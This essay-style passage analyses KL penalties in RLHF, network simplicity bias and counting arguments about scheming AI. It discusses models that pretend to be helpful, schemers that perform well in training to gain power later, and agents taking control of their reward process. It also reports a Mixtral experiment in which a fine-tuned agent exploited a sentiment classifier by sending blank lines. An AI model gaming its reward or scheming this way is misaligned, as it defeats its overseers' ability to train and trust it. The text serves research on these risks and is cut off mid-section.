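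Hubinger wanted a stricter standard than general resemblance to web text. He told Christiano it seemed very important to use RLHF in a way that corresponds to a *conditional* of the original model, meaning the model's own predictions given that some condition holds. In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of their 2023 sequence *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues explain how a reward could supply the condition. A prompt does this directly, by giving the exact text the model should treat as observed, while a reward does it indirectly, by accepting any output with a certain property. For example, if the model predicts camera images, a reward of 1 for a cat in the frame and 0 otherwise amounts to conditioning on a cat being there.

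This is attractive because a developer who knows the condition also knows what the model is predicting. If it predicts the work of careful human researchers, its outputs should have many of the safety benefits of imitating them. Prediction could also produce more capable outputs than imitation, since a model can predict people more capable than any in its training data if it expects such people to exist under the condition. Hubinger also doubted that human feedback would ever be good enough for a goal as complex as "actually say the truth". If it never is, staying close to existing data remains an important defence against a model that exploits the feedback.

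Hubinger and colleagues use the name *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* for the idea that RLHF produces such a conditional. They worry that it instead produces some sort of agent. They treat the Bayesian result as encouraging but not decisive. One reason for caution, given by a commenter on their post, is that the penalties in use are much weaker than ordinary updating would require, so training may resemble an update on a pretend dataset that contains each example 50 times.

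Unlike Korbak, they do not value variety for its own sake. They note that fine-tuned models often settle on one successful behaviour and stop trying others that might be equally good. A model trained to avoid harm, for instance, may start refusing innocuous requests. They take this as a sign that real models depart from the Bayesian limit, perhaps also in more worrying ways. Yet they suggest that the narrowing could be useful, because a pretrained model spreads its probability so widely that it sometimes writes things no human would.

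### The best action is not random

Christiano's objection depends on the difference between beliefs and actions. A model that is unsure what is true should have beliefs that cover several possibilities, but it should output whatever looks best given those beliefs. Suppose that a program has a bug, and a model gives cause A a probability of 60%, cause B 30% and cause C 10%, with a different repair for each. The model succeeds 60% of the time if it always proposes the repair for A, but only 46% of the time if it proposes each repair in proportion to the probability of its cause.

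Christiano allowed one exception, for a system that takes several samples with no memory of the earlier ones. With two attempts at the bug, repeating the best guess still succeeds 60% of the time, while two random draws succeed 68% of the time. But a model that can see its failed attempt tries A and then B, and succeeds 90% of the time. On the second attempt it is rewarded for solving the problem given that the first attempt failed, so the reward already favors a different answer. Christiano argued that if a user wants ten varied samples, the reward should measure variety, and he saw no reason why closeness to web text would be a particularly good substitute.

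He still saw two uses for a KL penalty. It keeps the model exploring, and it slows the model's changes enough for the reward model to stay reliable on its outputs. More speculatively, it might also help a human overseer, whose judgment could also become unreliable on unfamiliar outputs.

Neither use depends on the original pretrained model. A penalty on distance from a recent checkpoint would also slow the model's change, and since repeatedly updating the reference has the same effect as lowering β, the model could eventually move very far from where it started. Jacob Hilton, another participant, observed that a well-tuned PPO can do without the explicit penalty because the algorithm already limits the size of each step. Korbak answered that such limits are implicit KL penalties and can still be seen as updating a prior. This fairly describes a single step, but the prior for each step is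 then the latest model. Hubinger's argument holds only if the model stays close to the original predictor, which a series of small steps does not guarantee.

Recent practice looks more like Christiano's version. Many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty. Lambert reports that regularization is now returning with large-scale tool use, but that it limits drift from the distribution that generated the training samples rather than from a reference model. This is weak evidence about the wider dispute, because a program that checks answers is usually harder to exploit than a network trained on human preferences.

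### Models that act

Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student at University College London, asked about cases where a model queries a search engine or talks with a person during fine-tuning. In those cases, the environment supplies part of the text, so a good distribution over outputs is no longer the same as a good policy. Kirk expected future systems to take many such steps, and he wanted the optimal policy for them. He also distinguished collapse onto a bad output, which is a failure and can stall learning, from collapse onto the best output, which may be what a developer wants.

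Leftover randomness does more harm as the number of steps grows. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, the common answer earns no reward but keeps a probability of about 2.5%. An agent that faces 20 such choices in a row picks that answer at least once in about 40% of runs.

Korbak largely granted the point. He described an interactive policy as a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and agreed that in reinforcement learning one arguably wants a single best action in each. He thought the remaining difference was philosophical, over whether a language model should be a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts. Closeness to the original distribution might have only instrumental value for a decision-maker, but closeness to human knowledge and inference might matter in itself for a conversational system that serves as a store of knowledge and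 common sense. Kirk called the KL term an "optimisation hack", but conceded that its success might mean people had wanted the Bayesian posterior all along.

For an agent, KL divergence can also measure the wrong thing, because it measures changes in the probabilities of actions, whereas people care about changes in outcomes. Raising the probability of one word from 1% to 99% gives a KL divergence of 4.5 nats at that word, whether it ends a joke or authorizes a bank transfer. Limiting change can still make some harmful actions less likely. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* gives the example of rescuing a grandmother from a burning building. A model that changes only gradually is unlikely to blow up the building to get her out quickly, even if it expects a high reward, unless similar actions have succeeded before.

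### Different conditions, the same reward

Hubinger and colleagues raise a serious difficulty for their own approach. Even if fine-tuning for helpfulness does produce a conditional of the pretrained model, the condition could be "this is a very helpful AI", "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" or simply "the following text is helpful". All three are consistent with high reward.

Suppose the pretrained model is a mixture of possible writers, with 2% of its probability on helpful AIs, 0.5% on AIs that pretend to be helpful, and the rest on other writers. During training, both kinds of AI always write helpful text, and the other writers do so one time in ten.

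| Writer | Before fine-tuning | After one helpful text | After four helpful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helpful AI | 2% | 16% | 80% |
| An AI pretending to be helpful | 0.5% | 4% | 20% |
| Anyone else | 97.5% | 80% | 0.4% |

The evidence nearly eliminates the other writers, but the helpful AI remains exactly four times as likely as the pretender. A thousand more helpful texts would not change that ratio. If the conditioning view is right, the prior alone determines the relative probability of these two, and the difference between them matters only in a later situation where the pretender would behave differently. The persona selection model of 2026 relies on a similar view of a pretrained model as a mixture of characters.

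Many rewards are ambiguous in this way. Hubinger and colleagues consider a reward for simulated camera images that human raters find beautiful. The model might condition on the world being more beautiful than its training data suggested, on the tastes of these particular raters, or on a sycophantic person who wants their approval. To make the condition clearer, they suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property and using its logarithm as the reward. Failing that, a bounded reward limits how far the update can go. These measures make the size of an update easier to interpret, but they cannot separate the helpful AI from the pretender, because the two produce the same text and so receive the same ratings.

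Christiano's approach has the same problem. He wanted developers to capture more accurately what they care about and then optimize it, which would require a test that the pretender fails. Without such a test, the two policies tie for the highest reward, so maximizing reward does not favor either one. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that, if the conditioning hypothesis is true, current techniques may not be able to produce anything other than a predictor. A developer who used RLHF to build something else would then get a conditioned predictor anyway.

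### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about what a language model is for, which no experiment will settle. Much of the rest depends on how badly rewards fail. Feedback good enough for complex tasks would remove one of Hubinger's main reasons for staying close to existing data. If feedback stays poor, it matters how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a KL penalty can work well when extreme errors in the reward are very rare. When they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the model they started from.

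A second uncertainty is whether the pretrained model is safe, since staying close to it helps only if it is. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers teaching a pretrained model the skills that another copy has gained through reinforcement learning, in the hope of not passing on that copy's bad tendencies. This helps most if the pretrained model is not coherently misaligned, which Redwood Research considers a good assumption for models not much more powerful than today's. Other researchers are less comfortable with that assumption and worry that a future pretrained model might be scheming.

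Experiments can also test whether real fine-tuned models are conditionals of their pretrained versions. Hubinger and colleagues found a hint that they are in work by Gao and colleagues, where larger models mostly started from a better baseline and did not gain much more from RLHF than smaller ones. This would be expected if scale improves the prior, but Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that rival theories might well predict the same result. The loss of variety in fine-tuned models' answers is evidence that they are not strictly conditionals, because equally rewarded answers should keep their pretrained proportions.

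If two characters earn the same reward, something else must determine which one training selects. The table is based on the assumption that the pretrained proportions determine this, in which case the choice would depend mainly on the training text. Gradient descent might instead favour whichever character the network can reach or represent more easily.

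## The view that the network's own bias still decides

Many different networks could fit the same corpus and reward equally well and still behave differently on other inputs. On one view, the network's bias towards simple functions, which it has before any training, therefore still determines much of what the finished model does. Most of the evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to sample the functions they compute.

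### Drawing a network at random

The smallest case is a single artificial neuron with one input x, which is 0 or 1. The neuron outputs "yes" when w·x + b is positive, and we draw the weights w and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. It can compute four functions: always yes, always no, copy the input and reverse the input. The two constant functions each have a probability of 3/8, and the other two have 1/8 each. The input changes the output only when w and b have opposite signs and w is larger in magnitude, which happens in a quarter of draws.

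Suppose we have one training example, in which input 0 gives "yes". This eliminates "always no" and "copy". Of the two functions left, "always yes" was three times as likely as "reverse", so the prediction for input 1 is "yes" with probability 3/4. The training example doesn't cover input 1, so this prediction depends on how the neuron turns random weights into functions.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the same thing in a larger network, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Each function is a string of 128 yes/no answers, one for each combination of inputs. They sampled as many as ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed a rule under which the most common function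 appears about once in 89 draws, the second most common half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

The common functions were also simple, as the researchers had expected from a bound on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Ideally K(f) would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the function's 128 answers. No algorithm can compute that in general, so the researchers used a measure based on file compression, under which a string with repeating patterns is simple. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

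The bound holds for many maps from inputs to outputs, provided that the map is simple to describe and many inputs lead to the same output. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives the form any bias will take but does not prove that a map is biased, which has to be shown by sampling. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training, wonders whether a closely related bound is nearly vacuous. For any distribution over functions, we can invent a code that gives the common ones short labels, which makes them "simple" by construction. He finds the compression results more substantive. A compression algorithm, after all, defines simplicity without reference to the network.

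### How strong the bias has to be

Even a very strong bias towards simple functions can fail to make a simple function the likely outcome, because there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

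Earlier studies could hardly vary a network's simplicity bias, so some other property might have explained why networks succeed on new examples. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varies the bias using the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its total input. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers used tanh, an S-shaped curve, because larger random weights weaken the simplicity bias of a tanh network.

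They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks got every answer right, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 made significantly fewer errors than those with a standard deviation of 8. Even the networks with a standard deviation of 8 gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was not enough to offset the number of functions, which grows as 2^K with complexity K. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions consistent with the training examples did no better than chance.

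### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

The results about P(f) apply to trained networks only if gradient descent tends to find the same functions as drawing weights at random until some fit the data. Two earlier papers give theoretical reasons to expect a similar match for the weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers SGD with a constant step size, which approaches good weights and then bounces around them. With suitable training settings, this bouncing approximates sampling from a Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the match would be closer if the noise in SGD were constant and equal in all directions.

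Mingard's 2020 study compared functions. In its main experiment, the researchers trained a network on 10,000 images to tell odd from even handwritten digits, then recorded its answers on 100 new images, which can be labeled in about 10³⁰ ways. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights. To approximate random sampling, they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

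Under both methods, the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability. The two methods' probabilities for each labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Other optimizers, a convolutional network and a recurrent network trained on film reviews gave broadly similar results, with small differences that depended on training settings such as the batch size.

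This is good evidence that most of the bias in networks of this kind is present before training and that SGD adds comparatively little. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the tasks had two possible answers and training normally stopped once every training example was correct, which a language model never achieves on its corpus. Mingard and colleagues themselves think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

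### Random weights and random programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction based on a similar formula. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, describe it as Bayesian prediction over every computable way of continuing a sequence, where each program has a prior weight of 2^(−length). This gives the same result as running a universal computer on random bits. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. In the comparison with neural networks, random weights replace the random bits, and the architecture replaces the computer.

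Solomonoff's prior guarantees a substantial probability to everything that has a short program. The bound for networks only limits the probability of complex functions, so a particular simple function may still be improbable. The rule "add the numbers, divide by 7 and check whether the remainder is small" takes one line of code, but its answers switch back and forth as the inputs increase. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) trained a ReLU network on three rules of this type. The network could fit the training examples for all three, but it generalized only for the rule whose answers switched least often.

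Solomonoff's prior also ignores running time, so a short program that takes a billion years still counts as simple. A standard transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, although it can do more by writing out its reasoning. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Theorists often ignore this because changing the language adds at most a constant to the length, but Carlsmith is unsure when such constants are small enough to neglect. The choice of a network's architecture is similar to the choice of language, and its effects are large.

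### Which networks have the bias

Teney and colleagues gave random weights to many kinds of untrained network and measured the complexity of the functions they computed, using compressibility and two measures of how rapidly the output varies with the input. Virtually every ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth and the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Even the single neuron is less likely to compute a constant function when its weight is larger relative to b. If w is typically ten times as large as b, the probability of each constant function falls from 3/8 to about 0.27, close to the 1/4 it would have if all four functions were equally likely.

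Other components also affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lower it, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raises it. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, largely removes the effect of weight size. Transformers contain all of these. When Teney and colleagues prompted untrained copies of GPT-2 with one random token, the copies produced relatively compressible sequences, and replacing the activation function changed how compressible the sequences were. The researchers suggest that these components became popular because they suit real-world data, much of which has simple patterns.

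A stronger simplicity bias is not always better. In another experiment, each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and either one was enough to predict the label. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour, while those with an intermediate bias were the best at reading the digit.

The bias is therefore real, but it depends on the network's design, and developers can change it. This is also true of transformers trained on language. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the nonlinear functions in small models, which altered how well the models learned web text, code and mathematics. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a finding that the scale of a transformer's initial weights can affect whether it generalizes or memorizes.

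### Two ways into a post-trained model

During pretraining, the network's bias matters most where the corpus contains little relevant text. The probabilities the model assigns there become part of π0 and enter the posterior formula in the same way as those it learned from millions of examples. Suppose a user describes an emergency unlike anything in the corpus, and two possible replies would earn equal reward. The optimal policy keeps the pretrained ratio of their probabilities, even though that ratio is an extrapolation.

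Cohen and colleagues argue that an ideal Bayesian imitator in a new situation must give some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take, especially if those actions are simple. This argument supports their theorem about the limits of KL penalties.

During fine-tuning, many changes to the weights can earn the same reward on the training prompts but lead to different behaviour on other prompts. The online discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Belrose and Pope (2024), includes an example from Langosco and colleagues. They trained a network to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Collect the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and the network learned to go right. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. This network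 had no pretraining on text, but the same ambiguity can arise in a language model. The KL penalty doesn't remove it, because two changes can also produce the same divergence on the training prompts.

Sometimes the bias helps the developer. For example, the same discussion mentions that chat models fine-tuned on English instructions can also follow instructions in other languages.

### From simple functions to motives

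Carlsmith applies this kind of reasoning to the goals of advanced AI. He calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. One reason for expecting schemers is a counting argument. In the general form given in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

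Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that simply values gold coins has one specific goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, because high reward now would help it pursue that goal later. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well in training.

Carlsmith does not think it follows that training will probably produce a schemer. That would require every model to be about equally likely. He compares this to predicting where a friend will eat in a neighbourhood with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, when the friend may prefer Mexican food. Training can also overcome a very large imbalance. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step could halve the candidates, 100 steps would be enough to offset the ratio. Carlsmith gives more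 weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument, which is that scheming deserves substantial probability because so many goals could lead to it and no strong reason rules it out. He admits that this argument is unprincipled. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme, an estimate that also draws on other considerations.

A related argument is that schemers can have simpler goals because they have so many to choose from. Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a simpler goal would save. If 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would have to understand honesty and reward anyway to do well in training, so it would save only the parameters needed to turn a known concept into a goal, which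 may be extremely few. He guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do outweighs this saving.

Carlsmith's estimate works well if simplicity matters only because spare parameters can be used to get more reward. It works less well if training has a built-in bias like the one in small networks. When probability is proportional to 2^(−K), a goal that is 20 bits shorter makes a model about a million times as likely, even if the whole model takes trillions of bits to describe. But experiments on seven-input networks cannot show whether a bias this fine exists in a large language model, or whether such a model has a separate goal whose length we could measure.

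Belrose and Pope respond with a counting argument that leads to a plainly false conclusion. Among the functions that fit a training set, those that fail on new examples vastly outnumber those that generalize, so by this reasoning training should almost always produce networks that fail. They cite a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. The number of functions consistent with those problems has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of these functions add correctly, but networks trained on the task do generalize. Networks can also represent the functions that fail. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, and the weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalized.

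Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving possibilities equal probability when we know no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their addition example refutes counting functions as if they were equally likely, but not counting weight settings, which is how Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(f). The bias they found helps explain why networks generalize. Hubinger and other commenters similarly replied that most of the probability could still fall on unwanted goals even after simpler goals are counted more heavily. That is possible, but the claim isn't backed by a measurement like the one for Boolean functions, in which researchers sampled weights and checked which functions were common.

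Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of networks make scheming less likely. In their view, networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could succeed. This extrapolates far from the evidence. Teney and colleagues measured how small networks respond to changes in raw numerical inputs, but a language model takes text as input and routinely changes its answer because of a single word such as "not".

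A deeper disagreement is about what a goal is. Belrose and Pope treat a goal as a way of describing behaviour, and they think a model learns its behaviour largely by imitating its training data. Their example is a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many plans and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They regard the classifier's choice as a Bayesian update on the language model's prior over plans. Strong selection would probably find plans that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, but they see no reason to expect it to produce a scheme to prevent lawsuits.

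### Starting from pretrained weights

The prior P(f) describes randomly drawn weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones. The closest equivalent to P(f) would be the share of small, high-reward changes to the pretrained weights that lead to a given behaviour. This share could be very different from P(f), because a pretrained network already represents concepts such as honesty, so a small change may produce behaviour that random weights would almost never produce.

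Carlsmith's point about reusing concepts is an argument of this kind. A pretrained model already has many concepts, so what matters is how much more it takes to specify a goal, and "be helpful" might need no more than "gain power". He also considers the argument that SGD moves a model to the nearest goal that earns full reward. Schemer-like goals are so varied that one may be close by, but he allows that an ordinary goal may be closer.

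Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive the exact bias for a very simple network in which each input feature has its own weights in two layers. When several solutions fit the fine-tuning data, training finds the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for using a feature depends on how strongly the network used it after pretraining and on the scale of the random weights before pretraining.

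The initial scale can strongly affect how much fine-tuning favors features learned in pretraining. Suppose both layers start at the same scale, and the output weights return to zero before fine-tuning. If the initial scale is 0.01, the researchers' formula gives a penalty of 0.23 for reusing a feature that had a coefficient of 1 after pretraining, and 1.81 for using a new feature equally strongly. If the initial scale is 10, the two penalties differ by less than 1%, so pretraining has almost no effect on which solution fine-tuning finds. The researchers found that the same initial settings also affected generalization after fine-tuning in image networks and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

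In an experiment by Teney and colleagues, the architecture mattered more than the starting weights. They began gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simplicity, and training did not lead to complex solutions. A complex starting function is a much cruder change than pretraining on a large corpus, so the result is weak evidence about whether a language model's pretrained tendencies would persist. A counting argument about a fine-tuned model would have to count changes to its pretrained weights, and the answer would depend partly on the text used in pretraining.

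## Whether a KL penalty holds a strong optimizer to the pretrained model

Developers add a KL penalty hoping that a model close to π0 will behave much like the people whose text it learned from. Cohen and colleagues argue that it won't if the optimizer is strong enough. The penalty is meant to enforce the principle in their title, "don't do anything I wouldn't do", where "I" is someone the developer trusts, but it measures distance from a model of that person. They prove that a policy can stay fairly close to the model while doing things the person would never do.

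### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Pretraining trains an imitator on people's behaviour, which makes KL(people‖imitator) small. During fine-tuning, the penalty keeps KL(tuned‖imitator) small. A developer who trusts the people also wants KL(tuned‖people) to be small, but small values of the first two divergences don't guarantee this, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

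Cohen and colleagues show this with Bernoulli (yes-or-no) distributions. Suppose the people never press a certain button, while the imitator and the tuned model each press it 1% of the time. KL(people‖imitator) is −log 0.99, about 0.01 nats, and KL(tuned‖imitator) is zero. But KL(tuned‖people) is infinite, because the tuned model sometimes presses the button and the people never do. As the 1% shrinks toward zero, KL(people‖imitator) does too, but KL(tuned‖people) stays infinite.

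The imitator's 1% can come from limited data rather than bad training. By the formula for the coin, a learner with a uniform prior that has seen people leave the button alone 100 times assigns a probability of 1/102 to a press next time. An optimizer that earns reward by pressing can make the next press certain with a KL divergence of log 102, or 4.6 nats, from this learner. If the penalty measured divergence from the people themselves, it would be infinite.

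### The price of switching to reward-seeking

The main theorem concerns an agent that alternates actions and observations in one long sequence, with no resets. Trusted people chose the first k actions. The imitator ξ starts from Solomonoff's prior, which weights each program by 2^(−program length), and updates on what the people did. A utility function U scores whole histories from 0 to 1 and only approximates what the designers want.

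An event E is a condition on the history, such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House". E is unprecedented if it has never held before. K(·) is again the length in bits of the shortest program.

In words, the theorem says that when an unprecedented event occurs, some policy can earn nearly the best achievable utility at a limited KL cost. For the rest of the agent's life, that policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most the number of bits needed to describe the utility function, the event and one target number, plus a constant. In symbols, let h be the history so far and V* the best achievable value, with ξ also predicting how the environment will respond. There is a constant d such that for every U, every unprecedented E and every target v below V*, some policy π has a value above v and

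KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d.

The proof begins with a program that searches for a policy worth more than v and then follows that policy. No program can compute ξ exactly, so this one needs the number v·ξ(h) as an input to determine when to stop searching, which is why the number appears in the bound.

Now take any predictor ν in the mixture and build a twin: "If E has not happened, do what ν does. If it has, follow the reward-seeking policy." The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer than ν's, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights. Every predictor has such a twin. When E occurs, the twins therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight between them, and for any later sequence of actions

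ξ(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π(actions).

KL(π‖ξ) is the average of log(π/ξ) over the actions π takes. Since this logarithm never exceeds Δ·log 2, the divergence is at most Δ bits, or Δ·ln 2 ≈ 0.69Δ nats.

The paper prints the bound as Δ/log 2. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 is 1, so this matches the bound the argument gives. With natural logarithms, which the paper's experiments use, the printed bound is about twice as large as it needs to be. For 100 bits, it is 144 nats, while the argument gives 69. The printed bound is still true, but it overstates the KL divergence needed for the switch.

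The bound does not depend on how long the agent runs, because the switch adds to the KL divergence only once. Suppose the added program is ten bits long, so that the twins hold 1/1,024 of the weight, and that every other predictor gives the reward-seeking action zero probability. The first such action adds log 1,024, or 6.9 nats. Bayes' rule then eliminates those other predictors, leaving only the twins. The twins predict everything the agent does next, so later actions add nothing.

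A fixed KL coefficient has the same weakness. At β = 1, a switch that adds 69 nats of KL divergence lowers the objective by 69 points. If the switch also raises reward by 0.1 points per step, the gain outweighs the penalty after about 700 steps. The agent can also wait. KL divergence adds up over time, so an agent that imitates the pretrained model faithfully until E occurs has still used none of the divergence it is allowed.

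Cohen and colleagues take the premise that near-maximal reward is harmful from earlier work; the theorem does not prove it. Their main example is an agent that could get permanent high reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the premise by giving conditions under which virtually any objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. It also shows that limiting capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. A KL budget could serve as such a limit, but Cohen and colleagues' result suggests it would have to be tight.

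Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 would let an agent move 1% of its probability onto anything, including actions the trusted person would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-maximizing actions gain probability under such a limit, even when the base policy is the trusted person rather than an imitation. A finite KL divergence, by contrast, rules out any action that has zero probability under the base policy.

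### Why more data hardly helps

The bound does not include k, the number of human actions. More data can only raise K(E), because the simplest events will already have happened. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "T steps have passed", which is always new when it occurs and takes about K(T) bits to describe. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a future time step that is simple to describe.

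That moment may come long after any real agent has stopped running, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. But even an ordinary step number takes only about log₂T bits to write down, plus a small overhead. After a trillion steps that is about 40 bits, or 28 nats, and a thousand times more data would add only about 10 bits. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

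A predictor and its twin fit the training data equally well, so their relative weights depend only on the length of the added program, which is a matter of inductive bias. The prior in fine-tuning therefore reflects that bias as well as the data, and the KL penalty preserves both. If the corpus were the same but the bias gave much less weight to programs containing a switch, the same KL budget would allow the optimizer less freedom.

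A real language model may have such a bias. The reward-seeking program is short, but running it means searching through possible policies, which could take an astronomical amount of computation. Solomonoff's prior puts no limit on computation, whereas a transformer has only a limited amount available. The KL divergence needed to switch to reward-seeking could therefore be far higher in a real model than the theorem's bound. It could also be lower if the corpus contains many stories in which an AI starts pursuing its own ends.

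### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. They fine-tuned an agent to write the teacher's lines in a conversation. The pretrained Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the reference model. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

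They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token and could not find a setting that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning. So they built a cap into the network that limited the KL divergence over a whole episode to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat cap and four with the 10-nat cap, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

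With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send blank lines. The student tended to reply with a blank line too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Each reply earned a separate reward, so short exchanges left room for more replies, and the teacher even switched from double to single spacing to fit more in. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the teacher was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation blank.

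Both kinds of agent used most of their KL budget in the first few replies. After several blank lines, the pretrained model assigns a high probability to more of them, so continuing adds little divergence. This resembles the one-time increase in divergence in the proof. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length without changing the total budget, blank replies stayed about as common for the 10-nat agents and became more common for the 20-nat agents, even though the average divergence per token had fallen. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the per-token figure.

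GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named model won, with 95% margins of error between 2 and 5 points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against the pretrained model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the pretrained model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

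More optimization made the teacher worse and simpler. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent had also moved far from human behaviour. Conditioning a distribution on an event that happens once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) samples gives a KL divergence of 10 nats from the original. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data while staying within 10 nats of the model trained on it.

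This judgment about the data is not based on a count. Web text also includes blank templates and damaged transcripts, so Mixtral may have learned from real examples that blank lines follow blank lines. In that case, the silence would reflect the corpus more than the model's extrapolation from it.

The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them, whereas silence is simple for a different reason. The agent did not visibly switch to a general pursuit of reward, nor did it wait for an unprecedented event. The experiment does show that a language model can give a simple and undesirable behaviour enough probability for reinforcement learning to find it within a modest KL budget.

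In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader suspected that such strange, low-divergence outputs would still look strange in a high-level summary, which would give developers another way to catch them. The reader noted that the idea still needed testing.

### Overoptimization curves

Before this theorem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured the gap between reward and quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the gold reward rose and then fell.

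With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n sampling: R = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d).

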